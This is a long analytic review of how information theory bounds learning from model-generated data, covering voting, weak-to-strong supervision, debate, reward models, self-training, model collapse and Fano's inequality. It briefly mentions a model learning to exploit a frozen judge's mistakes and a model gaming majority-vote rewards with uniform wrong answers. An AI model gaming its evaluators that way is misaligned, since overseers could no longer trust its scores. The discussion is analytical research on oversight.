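Li and colleagues use the bound to explain why training on model-written data sometimes works. They call a training process information-open if I(X;S|D) is greater than zero. Their leading examples of the signal S are proof checkers, compilers and software tests. The model produces varied attempts, and the signal selects the good ones. Without the signal, the process is closed, and they expect the model to get worse.

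The proof checker doesn't fit this definition. Let X be whether a particular proof is valid, and let D include the proof and the rules of the logic. These determine the verdict, so an ideal reasoner could predict it, and I(X;S|D) is zero. A chain with a proof checker is therefore closed by the formal criterion.

The example works if D leaves out the rules, because the verdicts then carry information about them. But if the checker is a program k bits long, all the verdicts it will ever give carry at most k bits beyond what is in the proofs, because the program and the proofs determine them. For a 100-kilobyte program, that limit is 800,000 bits, yet a model may keep improving over many millions of verdicts. An ideal reasoner with a copy of the program wouldn't need any of them, so the model is mostly gaining the results of computation, including which kinds of attempt tend to succeed.

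So the criterion counts some computation as information. AlphaZero is another example, since the rules of chess determine who has won each game it plays against itself. Software tests combine human information with computation. A programmer who writes that a function should return 12 for a certain input gives information about what the function is for, while running the function to check this is computation.

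The difference may not matter much to a developer who only wants to know whether training will collapse, but it matters for predicting what a chain can learn. A chain with a perfect proof checker could become far better at mathematics than its human base and still have no way to find out whether the drug trial took place. Replacing mutual information with usable information would make the criterion more accurate, because the checker's verdict is usable information for any model that can't check the proof itself.

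### Adding more people

If eleven independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 92% of the time. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) traces this to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters' errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

D now contains eleven verdicts, which raises the ceiling, but shared errors limit the gain. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the questions but, because of a common misconception, only 30% of the time on the rest. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall.

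| Number of judges | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 80.6% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | 80.0% |

With the misconception, adding judges eventually makes the result slightly worse, because a large group is almost certain to be wrong on one question in five.

A standard formula converts n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

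n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A group of judges is never worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between judges. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten independent voters, and *Model Capability Dominates* calculates that eight runs of one model with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent runs. The correlation in the table's example is about 0.19, which limits any number of judges to the worth of about five independent ones.

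The formula measures how much the share of votes fluctuates, which isn't quite the same as how often the majority is right. *Odds Law* proves that if a shared influence makes everyone less reliable but never pushes their accuracy below 50%, a large enough group still converges on the truth. The errors that remain in a large group come from questions on which the typical judge is more likely to be wrong than right.

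Language models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all fifteen was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the paper concludes that the group "knows" the answers. That is weak evidence, since fifteen random guesses at a question with four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

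A bare majority may not be the best rule when evaluators share errors. If wrongly accepting an answer is worse than wrongly rejecting one, it can be better to require more votes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, and used it to choose the threshold for such cases.

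Asking the same judge again can also help if the judge's errors vary. Li and colleagues had a judge model assess 1,000 responses against a checklist sixteen times each. For only 24% of the responses did it give the same verdict on every item all sixteen times, yet training with this judge worked well. They attribute this to random disagreements cancelling out, whereas a consistent bias would have built up.

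### Learning from many unreliable experts

A model trained to imitate many people can do better than any of them. *Transcendence* (2024) defines transcendence as a model outperforming the best expert who labelled its data.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) produced this effect with invented facts. They gave fictional names to the people and places in a database, so the facts couldn't have appeared in the pretraining data of their model, GPT-2. They then simulated experts who each knew 20% of the facts and had a randomly chosen false belief about each of the others. After training on text from 100 of these experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

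Suppose about twenty of a hundred experts state a fact correctly, and the other eighty give many different wrong answers, so few of them agree on any one. The model learns roughly these proportions. If it picks answers at random according to the proportions, it is right about as often as one expert. If it always gives its most probable answer, it is right much more often. The experts' combined statements contained the information about which answer was most common, although no single expert had it.

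The effect disappears if the experts share their mistakes. Abreu and colleagues point out that a model may still surpass everyone if people write mostly about what they know. This requires that the expert more likely to comment on a topic also tends to be the better of the two at it. A model can also combine what different people know. If one expert knows which town a person was born in and another knows which country the town is in, a model that has learned both facts can name the country of birth, which neither expert could do.

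### Weak-to-strong generalization

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong pretrained models on the predictions of weaker ones. The weak model stands in for a human supervising a more capable system. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes their finding that the strong models "consistently perform better than their weak supervisors". With a GPT-2-level supervisor and a GPT-4-level student, the student recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them.

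In the open-chain bound, D is the weak labels and S is the student's pretraining. Yao and colleagues studied the effect of S using versions of two models saved at successive stages of pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They trained each version on labels from a much smaller model to judge how helpful or harmless answers were. The earliest versions did no better than the smaller model, later ones did better, and then performance levelled off.

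Pretraining may help in the same way as Turgeman and Tirer's unlabelled points, which made a few labels much more useful. A pretrained model may already represent the difference between helpful and unhelpful answers, in which case it needs labels mainly to learn which group is the helpful one. A thousand labels that are each right 70% of the time can identify that group almost with certainty if their errors are independent.

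Yao and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to errors in the weak labels, as their mathematical model predicts. Their data also fit another explanation, that pretraining had stopped improving the model's representation of the concept. On the harmlessness task, the Pythia students' performance closely followed how well a simple linear classifier could read the concept from the pretrained model (R² of about 0.90).

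Pretraining isn't necessary. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can beat its teacher without any advantage in knowledge or capacity. Their teacher is a linear rule with p coefficients, fitted to noisy data, and the student is the same kind of rule, fitted to the teacher's predictions on m new inputs. If m is at least p, the student copies the teacher exactly. If m is smaller, many rules fit the predictions, and choosing the one with the smallest coefficients overall discards part of the teacher's rule.

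Discarding part of a rule can improve it. Suppose the true coefficients are 3 and 0.5, and the teacher's are 2.9 and 2. The teacher's squared errors add up to 2.26. If a student keeps the teacher's first coefficient and sets the second to zero, its squared errors add up to 0.26. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's model, the student tends to keep the directions in which the inputs vary most, without anyone choosing them. If the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, training on a suitable number of examples removes more error than signal.

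The student in this model has no more information about the true coefficients than the teacher's rule contained. By the decision form of the inequality, a predictor that made the best use of the teacher's coefficients could do at least as well as the student. The student improves on the teacher because the teacher didn't make the best predictions its coefficients allowed.

Other explanations also depend on the student copying its teacher imperfectly. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) finds that a student corrects its teacher's mistakes when it can't reproduce them without making further errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows that with plenty of data a student can correct wrong labels early in training, but lose some of the benefit if training goes on too long. Zeinalpour and Najafi also cite a large study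 of language models in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage.

This makes it uncertain how far the results carry over to human supervisors. If people share a misconception, it probably appears in the student's pretraining text. The student would then easily reproduce the mistake, and S would add little on exactly the questions where D is wrong.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

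People from different fields are less likely to share a misconception, and they can contribute even when none of them could answer the question. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers questions with K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For each question, a developer picks one specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in their field. A cardiologist, for example, may only be able to say that a patient's illness is not a heart disease.

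If four answers are equally likely, ruling one out supplies 0.42 of the 2 bits needed to identify the right one. If three specialists each rule out a different answer, only one remains, so together they supply all 2 bits.

With one specialist per question, a developer can measure a model's accuracy across many questions without learning most of the right answers. When the model is wrong, its answer matches the one the specialist ruled out once in K − 1 times on average. If q is the share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out answer, its accuracy is

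A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out answer 95% of the time is right 85% of the time.

These labels are weaker than full answers, so the developer needs more of them. If there are K options and the model is right a fraction A of the time, it takes 1 + (K − 2)/A rejections for every full answer to get the same precision. That is 3.5 rejections with four options and 80% accuracy, but 71 with sixteen options and 20% accuracy.

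Yin and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they evaluated a model that sorted Japanese financial reports into sixteen industries. They estimated its accuracy at 10.8% from rejections alone, with a standard deviation of about 16 points, and at 19.4% from ordinary labels. On medical abstracts the two estimates were closer, at 68.8% and 70.4%. They also used rejections to guide an automated search for better ways to organise AI agents, and the resulting systems beat several hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

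In these experiments, Yin and colleagues simulated the experts by generating rejections from the benchmarks' answer keys, so the rejections contained none of the mistakes that real experts might make, especially on an illness at the border of two fields. The method also needs a list of options that includes the right answer, and such a list is hard to draw up when judging the quality of a forty-page report.

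### Do teams of AI agents know more than one?

Tran and Kiela used the inequality to argue that a team of agents can't outdo an ideal reader of the full text, and then tested real models. They gave single models and several kinds of team the same cap on reasoning tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model writes while thinking). The questions required several linked facts. These are the averages over four models and two sets of questions:

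| Cap on reasoning tokens | Single model | Agents working in sequence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The single model did best at every token cap except the lowest, which allowed almost no reasoning. Debate had nearly caught up by the 10,000-token cap. The caps were only upper limits, and the single models used far fewer tokens than the teams.

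In a debate, both agents can work from the whole question, so an ideal reader would do equally well with either arrangement. The inequality therefore doesn't explain these differences, which must come from how well real models use the information they have. For example, on nine of 72 questions that a sequence of agents got right and a single Gemini model got wrong, the single model had written the right answer in its reasoning before giving a different one.

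Tran and Kiela also damaged the text before the models read it. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single model still did better, but at 70% the sequence of agents did clearly better. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single model still did better.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's *PACE* states when communication between agents could add information. If the agents' private evidence adds nothing about the answer beyond the evidence they all share, then conversation between them can't add anything either, because everything they say derives from the evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes that this applies only to ideal readers. Real models can gain from more computation on the same text, and conversation is one way to do that computation, so the result doesn't show whether debate or voting works better.

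The paper compares voting and debate using results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025 for fourteen combinations of model and benchmark. On average, a single run was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote over five runs 74.7%. The five votes were the debaters' opening answers, so the developers would have got more correct answers by counting those and skipping the discussion.

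A simple model in the paper shows how this can happen. If each round of discussion corrects 30% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones, accuracy moves towards 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%, wherever it starts, so a group that begins at 80% gets worse. Discussion can also make errors more alike. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment with a small open model, five debaters unanimously gave a wrong answer to 16.4% of general-knowledge questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent runs.

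Those agents all had the same evidence. In another test, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence so that the agents had something to tell each other. Five agents had to choose between four candidates. All of them saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate. Six further criteria favoured the right one, and each agent saw two of those.

| Arrangement | Right answers |
|---|---|
| One model with all the evidence | 92.5% |
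| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| Debate, with messages from unrelated questions | 24.8% |
| Debate | 18.2% |
| Voting, estimated from up to five runs | 10.9% |
| Voting over 30 runs | 1.0% |

Voting did badly because each agent's own evidence pointed to the wrong candidate. Debate did better than voting but worse than guessing. Together the agents had all the information they needed, but all five mentioned all of their private criteria on only 6% of questions. They also gave in to each other. When an agent and its four partners all favoured the wrong candidate, the agent changed its mind 4% of the time in a real debate, compared with 63% when it read unrelated messages instead.

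The model had eight billion parameters, and stronger ones may share evidence better, but a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model did no better in a follow-up with 50 questions. It answered every question correctly when it had all the evidence and none correctly when the evidence was split. Private reasoning made up 94% of its writing.

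## Training models on the chain's own judgments

A team that votes, debates or splits up questions has to repeat the work for every new question. A developer can avoid repeating it by training a model on the team's answers to give such answers directly, as in amplification. That model's judgments can then train the next model. If nobody outside this loop grades the answers, any improvement looks like bootstrapping, which the data processing inequality seems to rule out.

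### Can a chess machine outplay its designer?

W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, asked in *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?* (1952) whether a machine could develop a better strategy than its designer was able to give it. He set aside victory by brute analysis, since a machine that merely looks further ahead uses its designer's strategy faster than the designer could.

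Ashby argued that a machine could outplay its designer through random variation and selection. The machine changes its way of playing at random and keeps only the changes that lead to wins. Its designer has to be able to tell who won, but doesn't need to know which changes will help.

The random changes contain no information about good chess, so the selection has to supply it, a little at a time. A game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so its result carries at most 1.58 bits. Gwern points out that even a person who picks the best of 1,024 samples adds no more than 10 bits. If the machine plays only against itself, it gains only computation, but if it plays against people, the results also carry facts about how people play, and the chain is open.

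AlphaZero learned in this second way. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a program that started from random play and knew only the rules. Its neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v. Before each move, a search explores possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly, and arrives at a better set of move probabilities, π. The game eventually ends with a result z, which is 1, 0 or −1. Training adjusts the network to reduce

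(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the forecast towards what actually happened, and the other pulls the network's first impression of a position towards what the search found. The next games use the updated network, so each search starts from better first impressions.

Ashby's machine tries changes blindly and learns only whether they won. AlphaZero's search gives it a specific correction at every position, so it improves much faster. After four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it didn't win by analysing more positions. It is less clear whether AlphaZero would meet Ashby's condition against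 a human designer, because it analyses far more positions than a human can.

AlphaZero trained largely on its own judgments, but the rules of the game determined the result of each finished game. If the network overrated a kind of position, it lost games from those positions, and training on those results lowered its estimate.

### Why a reward model can help

No rule determines which of two summaries is better, so developers collect preferences from people. They can then train a language model on these preferences directly. Or they can train a reward model on the preferences, have it score new answers from the language model, and train the language model on those scores.

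The indirect route usually works better, even though, by the data processing inequality, neither the reward model nor the new answers can add information about what people want. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) investigates why.

They first proved that under ideal conditions it shouldn't. Both routes assume that the chance of a person preferring answer a to answer b depends on the difference between their rewards:

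P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

The indirect route fits the rewards r to the preferences, then trains the language model to give varied answers with high rewards. Ideally, the resulting model gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r. The direct route treats the logarithm of the model's probability for an answer as the reward and fits that to the preferences.

Suppose people prefer *a* to *b* 80% of the time. The rewards on the indirect route must then differ by log 4, or about 1.39, and the final model produces *a* four times as often as *b*. The log-probabilities on the direct route must differ by the same amount, which gives the same ratio. Swamy and colleagues prove that, in general, both routes end at the same model if the reward models and the language models can express the same set of rewards and training finds the best fit each time. A companion theorem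 covers the usual case, in which training also keeps the model close to its starting point.

In practice the indirect route did better. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to write summaries, using the same starting model, preferences, optimiser and settings for both routes. On the indirect route, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and the language model trained on the best and the worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the indirect route's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher. The reward model could even improve a language model that had already trained directly on the same preferences. The score that both routes are meant to optimise also improved, so the gain was not just a quirk of GPT-4o's judgments.

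They considered five explanations and found each of them wanting:

| Proposed explanation | Problem |
|---|---|
| The model's own samples are valuable in themselves | The reward model that labels them learned from the same preferences |
| The indirect route stays closer to the starting model | The difference remained when both routes used the same constraint |
| More samples make a good solution easier to find | Nearly tripling the number of texts barely helped |
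| Reward models make better use of varied data | The reward model still helped when all the preferences concerned one model's summaries |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | They did, but they were also better on familiar ones, which needs explaining too |

They favour the generation-verification gap as the explanation. A rule for judging routes through a maze only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a rule for walking the maze has to give a direction at every junction. A learner needs far fewer examples to learn the simpler judging rule, provided that it picks up simple rules more readily than complicated ones, as neural networks seem to. The reward model learns the simple rule from the preferences, and further training then computes which answers satisfy it. Direct training has to learn the complicated rule from the preferences themselves.

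A reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries about as well as one of the same size, which is indirect evidence that judging summaries is fairly simple. They also predicted that the advantage would disappear if judging were as hard as writing, and tested this in two ways. With summaries of only two words, the indirect route gained about one point at most. It gained nothing in the other test, which scored a summary by how many words it shared, in order, with a particular human-written one. A judge would need to know the human version, and anyone who knew it could copy it.

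Both predictions held, although two-word summaries make it hard for any method to beat another. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they failed to falsify the explanation. The explanation also predicts that the routes will converge with enough data, but the difference between them stayed about the same for every amount of data the researchers tried.

None of this conflicts with the inequality, because direct training falls well short of making ideal use of the preferences.

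The tendency to learn simple rules first can also do harm. Li and colleagues argue that training tends to converge on whichever part of a signal is easiest to learn, even if the developer intended another part. If raters favour long answers, a reward model will quickly learn the very simple rule "longer is better", and training on its scores will then push the language model strongly towards longer answers.

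### Storing computation in a model's weights

After enough games, AlphaZero's network could find moves without searching that earlier versions had found only by searching. Language models can learn from search in the same way, using a simpler kind called best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers and a scoring rule picks one. If the model then trains on the selected answers, it learns to produce in one attempt what used to take n. Gwern compares this to training a model to be as smart as an ensemble of n copies of itself.

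Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, studied the case where the model also scores its own answers. They call this sharpening and accept that it can't create information the model lacks. In their main version, an answer's score is the probability the model gives to the whole answer.

A model may not give its most probable answer, because it writes one word or piece of a word at a time. Suppose it begins its answer with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. After "Yes" it is equally likely to give each of three explanations, and after "No" it always gives the same one. If it takes the most likely option at each step, it gives one of the "Yes" answers, which has a probability of 20%, even though the "No" answer has a probability of 40%. Finding the most probable complete answer is intractable in the worst case, while calculating the probability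 of a given answer is quick, so a single model has a generation-verification gap.

Huang and colleagues had models write 50 answers to each question and trained them on the most probable one, without telling them which answers were right. Compared with the original model's step-by-step answers, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% on competition mathematics, 12% on logic questions and 2% on school arithmetic (relative increases, not percentage points). Mistral-7B gained about 9% on competition mathematics, with a wide margin of error. Typical gains would probably be smaller, because the researchers chose combinations of model and task where selection had already worked well, and reported the best version of the model from each training run.

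The gain depends on how often the model produces the answer it would score highest. If that answer has a probability of 5%, it has a 92% chance of appearing among 50 samples. If its probability is 0.1%, that chance falls to 5%, and training on samples that don't include the answer won't teach it. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that relies only on sampling and scoring needs a number of samples proportional to the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of the best-scoring answer. Methods that deliberately explore unlikely answers can sometimes use far fewer samples, if the model's answers share enough structure that one helps predict others.

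More samples don't help if the score is a poor guide to quality. In some tests, accuracy fell as the number of samples grew. Sometimes the model was too weak for its probabilities to mean much. In other cases the score was higher for short answers, which tend to be more probable, and the model skipped the reasoning it needed.

### When the selector is the model itself

In the "Yes" and "No" example, choosing the most probable complete answer gives "No", while a majority vote gives "Yes". Both rules use only the model's own probabilities, without access to the truth. Huang and colleagues found that majority voting generally helped more than choosing the most probable answer, but they tested voting only to select answers, not as a training signal.

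Their formulas show what happens when such training continues. One version of sharpening raises every probability to a power and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At one setting the power is 2, so each round squares the probabilities. Suppose a model gives the right answer to question A 45% of the time and two wrong answers 35% and 20% of the time. On question B the right answer has 35%, and the wrong ones have 45% and 20%. If the model scores its own answers afresh in each round, its accuracy changes like this:

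| Rounds of training | Right on A | Right on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 35% | 40% |
| 1 | 55% | 34% | 45% |
| 2 | 71% | 26% | 49% |
| 3 | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| Many | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The average score rises by ten points and then levels off. It ends where a majority vote over many samples from the original model would have scored, so the training has only taught the model to give the answers that vote would have chosen.

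On question B, the training amplifies an error and then loses information. At the start, ten samples would include the right answer 99% of the time, and anyone who could check the answers could pick it out. After three rounds, the chance that ten samples include it falls to 71%, and eventually the right answer never appears.

With majority-vote rewards, the model earns a reward whenever its answer agrees with most of its other answers to the same question. A model that always gives the same answer to a question therefore earns the maximum reward, even if the answer is wrong, and even if it answers "0" to every question. The reward pushes the model in a useful direction as long as the majority is usually right, but it doesn't prevent this kind of collapse. The collapse also won't show up in the agreement rate, which will be perfect.

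*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much models can gain from their own verdicts. It defines the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of a model's answers after filtering by its verdicts, minus the accuracy of all its answers. Suppose a model is right half the time, and accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Two-thirds of the accepted answers are right, so the gap is about 17 percentage points.

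Further rounds help if the model's mistakes as a judge are random. With fresh errors in every round, the same acceptance rates would take the model from 67% to 80% and then 89%. But if the model makes the same mistakes every time, the wrong answers that survive the first round are the ones it always accepts, so a second round leaves it at 67%.

Song and colleagues found that the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, regardless of model size, and that the answers became less varied. This is closer to the pattern for consistent mistakes. Combining methods of verification may be a modest remedy. Different methods, such as scoring answers separately or comparing them in pairs, picked out noticeably different answers, and a combination worked better than a single method.

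The smallest models got some questions right, but with nearly every verification method, filtering their answers by their own verdicts did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. The gain from filtering, as a share of the possible improvement, grew with the computation used in pretraining, at least for some verification methods. If that trend holds, newer models trained with more computation should gain more from judging their own answers than the models in these experiments did.

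Most models did not improve themselves on tasks that required retrieving facts. This makes sense if the gain comes from computation, because a model can recheck the steps of a proof it has written out, but can check a date it has misremembered only against the same memory.

### Model collapse

The methods so far use a rule to choose between a model's answers. When each model instead trains on text sampled from the previous one, without any such selection, the models can deteriorate, which is called model collapse.

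Rare things tend to disappear first. Suppose one text in a thousand mentions a certain disease, and each model trains on a thousand texts written by its predecessor. There is a 37% chance that none of those texts mentions the disease. If that happens and the new model has no other source, neither it nor its successors will learn that the disease exists. The information is lost, and no cleverer use of the remaining texts could recover it.

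The loss depends on discarding the original data. Li and colleagues note that deterioration is worst when synthetic text gradually replaces real text, and that mixing in real text every time can limit it. Gwern considers the collapse results irrelevant to practice, because developers never discard all their real data to train on random outputs. He adds that an old model's text can contain information that its successor lacks. For example, OpenAI says it has deleted GPT-3's training data, so GPT-3's output may contain information about books that were not in a later model's training data. Training the later model on that output would then open the chain to outside information.

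Zenil and colleagues use these results to argue more broadly against self-improvement. A new model that perfectly reproduces the old one's output is no better. Sampling or filtering can make the output differ, but nothing ensures that the difference is an improvement. A system therefore needs a standard that doesn't come from its own output, or it may just grow more consistent with itself.

Zenil and colleagues use a simple model to show how much outside correction is enough. If real data make up a share α of the training mix, a round of training leaves a fraction 1 − α of the model's error, and these fractions multiply over successive rounds. If the share of real data is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the original error is left after 99 rounds, even though the share is by then close to zero. But if the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half the error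 is never removed. They therefore reject the claim that every generation needs some fixed minimum of real data as too strong.

The problem in this model is uncorrected error. The model has no sampling noise, so without real data the error would stay the same and no information would be lost.

They conclude that self-improvement requires "symbolic model synthesis", the building and testing of explicit structures such as programs, equations and proofs. But they count any neural network that does this, and they describe the systems behind Claude Fable and GPT Astra as already including it. They also accept that a machine could receive outside correction by running experiments and reading instruments with no people involved. These allowances make their position easier to defend, but the argument then applies to a loop of pure imitation and has little bearing on the systems that leading developers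 now build.

### Self-training with OLMo-2

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested pure imitation on models of a realistic size. They had versions of OLMo-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters each write a billion tokens, trained each model on its own text and repeated the process. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks for the runs in which the models wrote without a prompt.

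| Training text | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59.9 | 65.3 |
| Own text, one round | 59.5 | 64.5 |
| Own text, three rounds | 58.6 | 63.6 |
| Real text, one round | 60.6 | 65.3 |

Starting each text with a few words from the original training data didn't prevent the decline. Keeping only text that was more or less predictable to the model at best returned the smaller model to its starting score. GPT-4o chose real text over the smaller model's text 86% of the time in the first round and 98% in the third.

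Training on real text with the same settings was meant to show that the models' own text was to blame. It does so fairly well for the smaller model. For the larger one, real text only kept the average where it was, so the comparison rests on less than a point. (A different real corpus gave 66.3 and 65.1. The 66.3 is surprisingly high, since that model had already trained on the same corpus.)

It is hard to tell from benchmark scores whether the models lost information or only learned to give worse answers. The smaller model's results hint that it lost facts, because its largest drop, from 29.0 to 26.0, was on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, while its scores on common-sense completion hardly changed. But a model can also fail to retrieve a fact that is still in its weights. Briefly training the model on unrelated real text might distinguish the two cases, because any fact it recovered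 would not have been lost.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when self-improvement works, it is probably because human-designed pipelines "inject external intelligence". Their experiment can't establish this, because the models never judged whether their own answers were correct. The filter measured how predictable a text was, and a false statement can be very predictable. Huang and colleagues' models did improve by selecting their own answers, although people had chosen the questions and the scoring rule.

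### A judge that became stricter

Li and colleagues report a failure in a model that judges responses rather than writing them. They trained it to work out from the conversation what a user wanted, such as a short reply or a particular format, and to decide whether a response met those standards. They then repeatedly trained it on its own verdicts. With each round it accepted fewer of the same responses, and it eventually rejected nearly all of them, though each critique looked reasonable on its own.

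They present this as what the data processing inequality predicts. The inequality does predict that the judge won't learn more about what users want, but it doesn't predict that the judge will become stricter. It is equally consistent with a judge that becomes more lenient or never changes.

The judge may also have kept most of its information. Suppose it internally scores each response from 1 to 10, and its pass mark rises from 5 to 9 while the scores stay the same. If it then accepts only 2% of responses, each verdict supplies at most 0.14 bits, which makes the verdicts nearly useless. But the scores would still rank the responses as well as before, and a developer could correct the pass mark by showing the judge a few responses with known verdicts. If the ranking had deteriorated too, a new pass mark wouldn't be enough. Li and colleagues describe the episode briefly and without figures,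 so it is unclear whether the ranking deteriorated. The steady movement in one direction looks more like an uncorrected error than a gradual loss of information.

The proposed remedy is a standard that stays fixed as the model changes. The cited example is an Anthropic system for long tasks, in which one agent does the work and a separate, unchanging evaluator judges it. This system did much better than a single agent that judged its own work. But the evaluator was both separate and fixed, and either difference could explain the result, so the comparison is only weak evidence about drift.

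A frozen copy of the original judge would prevent drift, but by the open-chain bound, its verdicts add nothing to what the original judge contained. They can restore information that a later version has lost, so they can bring the chain back to its starting point but no further. The copy also keeps the original judge's mistakes, and a model that trains against it for long enough may learn to exploit them.

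### Keeping a self-play loop going

AlphaZero always had a suitable opponent because it played against itself, but a language model that trains on its own also has to invent its tasks. *Position: Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) divides such a loop into three roles: a proposer sets tasks, a solver attempts them and a verifier provides the training signal. Many of these systems soon stop improving. Based on experiments with a self-play coding task, the paper concludes that they keep producing more data, but the data doesn't contain more that the next version can learn. Like epiplexity, this idea concerns what a limited learner can extract.

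The difficulty of the problems can explain why training stagnates even when no information is lost and error isn't growing. If a proposer keeps setting problems that the solver can already do, the solver may learn nothing even if every verdict is correct. Problems it can never solve don't help either, because it never produces a successful attempt to learn from.

The paper recommends three changes. First, the proposer, solver and verifier should improve at different times, so that a role that has fallen behind can learn from the others. Second, the model should grow, or have more time to think, as the material becomes harder. Third, the system should seek new tasks and context from outside. The first two changes help a loop do more computation and store the results, which may be enough for a long time on a coding task with reliable tests. A loop that judges research reports would also need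 the third, because some of its questions are about facts.

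## Preferences, standards and facts that a chain cannot compute

A model cannot learn through self-training whether a reported drug trial took place, and even unlimited thinking would not settle many other questions. A person's preference between two good summaries may depend on something neither summary mentions, and a hospital's limit on acceptable risk doesn't exist until the hospital sets one. The argument against recursive evaluation holds for questions like these, and information theory can be used to calculate how often a chain must get them wrong.

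### Fano's inequality

Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, describe a result that converts missing information into a minimum error rate. If the target is equally likely to be any of M possibilities, and the evidence supplies I bits about it, then any rule for guessing the target has

error rate ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

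Here log₂ M is the uncertainty at the start. Suppose a person might have any of 1,024 equally likely sets of priorities for a report, so log₂ M is 10, and an evaluator receives 4 bits about which set it is. The error rate is then at least 1 − (4 + 1)/10, or 50%. Further processing won't lower this minimum, because it can't add to the 4 bits.

Whether an evaluator can actually reach 50% depends on what the 4 bits are about. Each of these sources supplies 4 bits:

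| What the source supplies | Best guess is right |
|---|---|
| Which of 16 equal groups contains the target | 1.6% |
| The exact target 40% of the time, and nothing otherwise | 40% |
| A named target that is right half the time, with errors spread evenly over the rest | 50% |

The formula is less useful when there are few possibilities. With 4 bits of information and 32 or fewer possibilities, it sets no floor on the error rate, and for a yes/no question this version of the inequality never sets one.

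### From values to ratings

Cao's *The Alignment Bottleneck* applies Fano's inequality to human feedback, which it models in two stages. First, a person turns what they value into a judgment of a specific case. Then they express that judgment as a rating, a comparison or a comment. Each stage has a limited capacity, and by the data processing inequality the information that gets through is at most the smaller of the two capacities. If a person's judgment of a report holds 6 bits about their priorities but the rating form has 16 options, at most 4 bits get through. A form with more options could raise this limit to 6 bits, but raising it further would require better judgment.

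(Channel capacity usually means the most information a fixed channel can carry, whatever one chooses to send through it. Cao instead takes the person's likely values as given, and asks how much information about them the best available way of judging or responding could carry.)

With a combined capacity of C bits, the average loss is at least

k × (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M)

where k is the smallest loss that results from acting on the wrong target. If every mistake counts fully, k is 1 and the formula is Fano's. But k can be very small. Suppose the task is to rank ten reports the way a person would, and the loss is the share of pairs in the wrong order. Two rankings may differ in only one of the 45 pairs, so k is 1/45. If all 3.6 million rankings are possible targets, 4 bits give a floor of just 1.7%. A smaller set of very different rankings might give a higher one.

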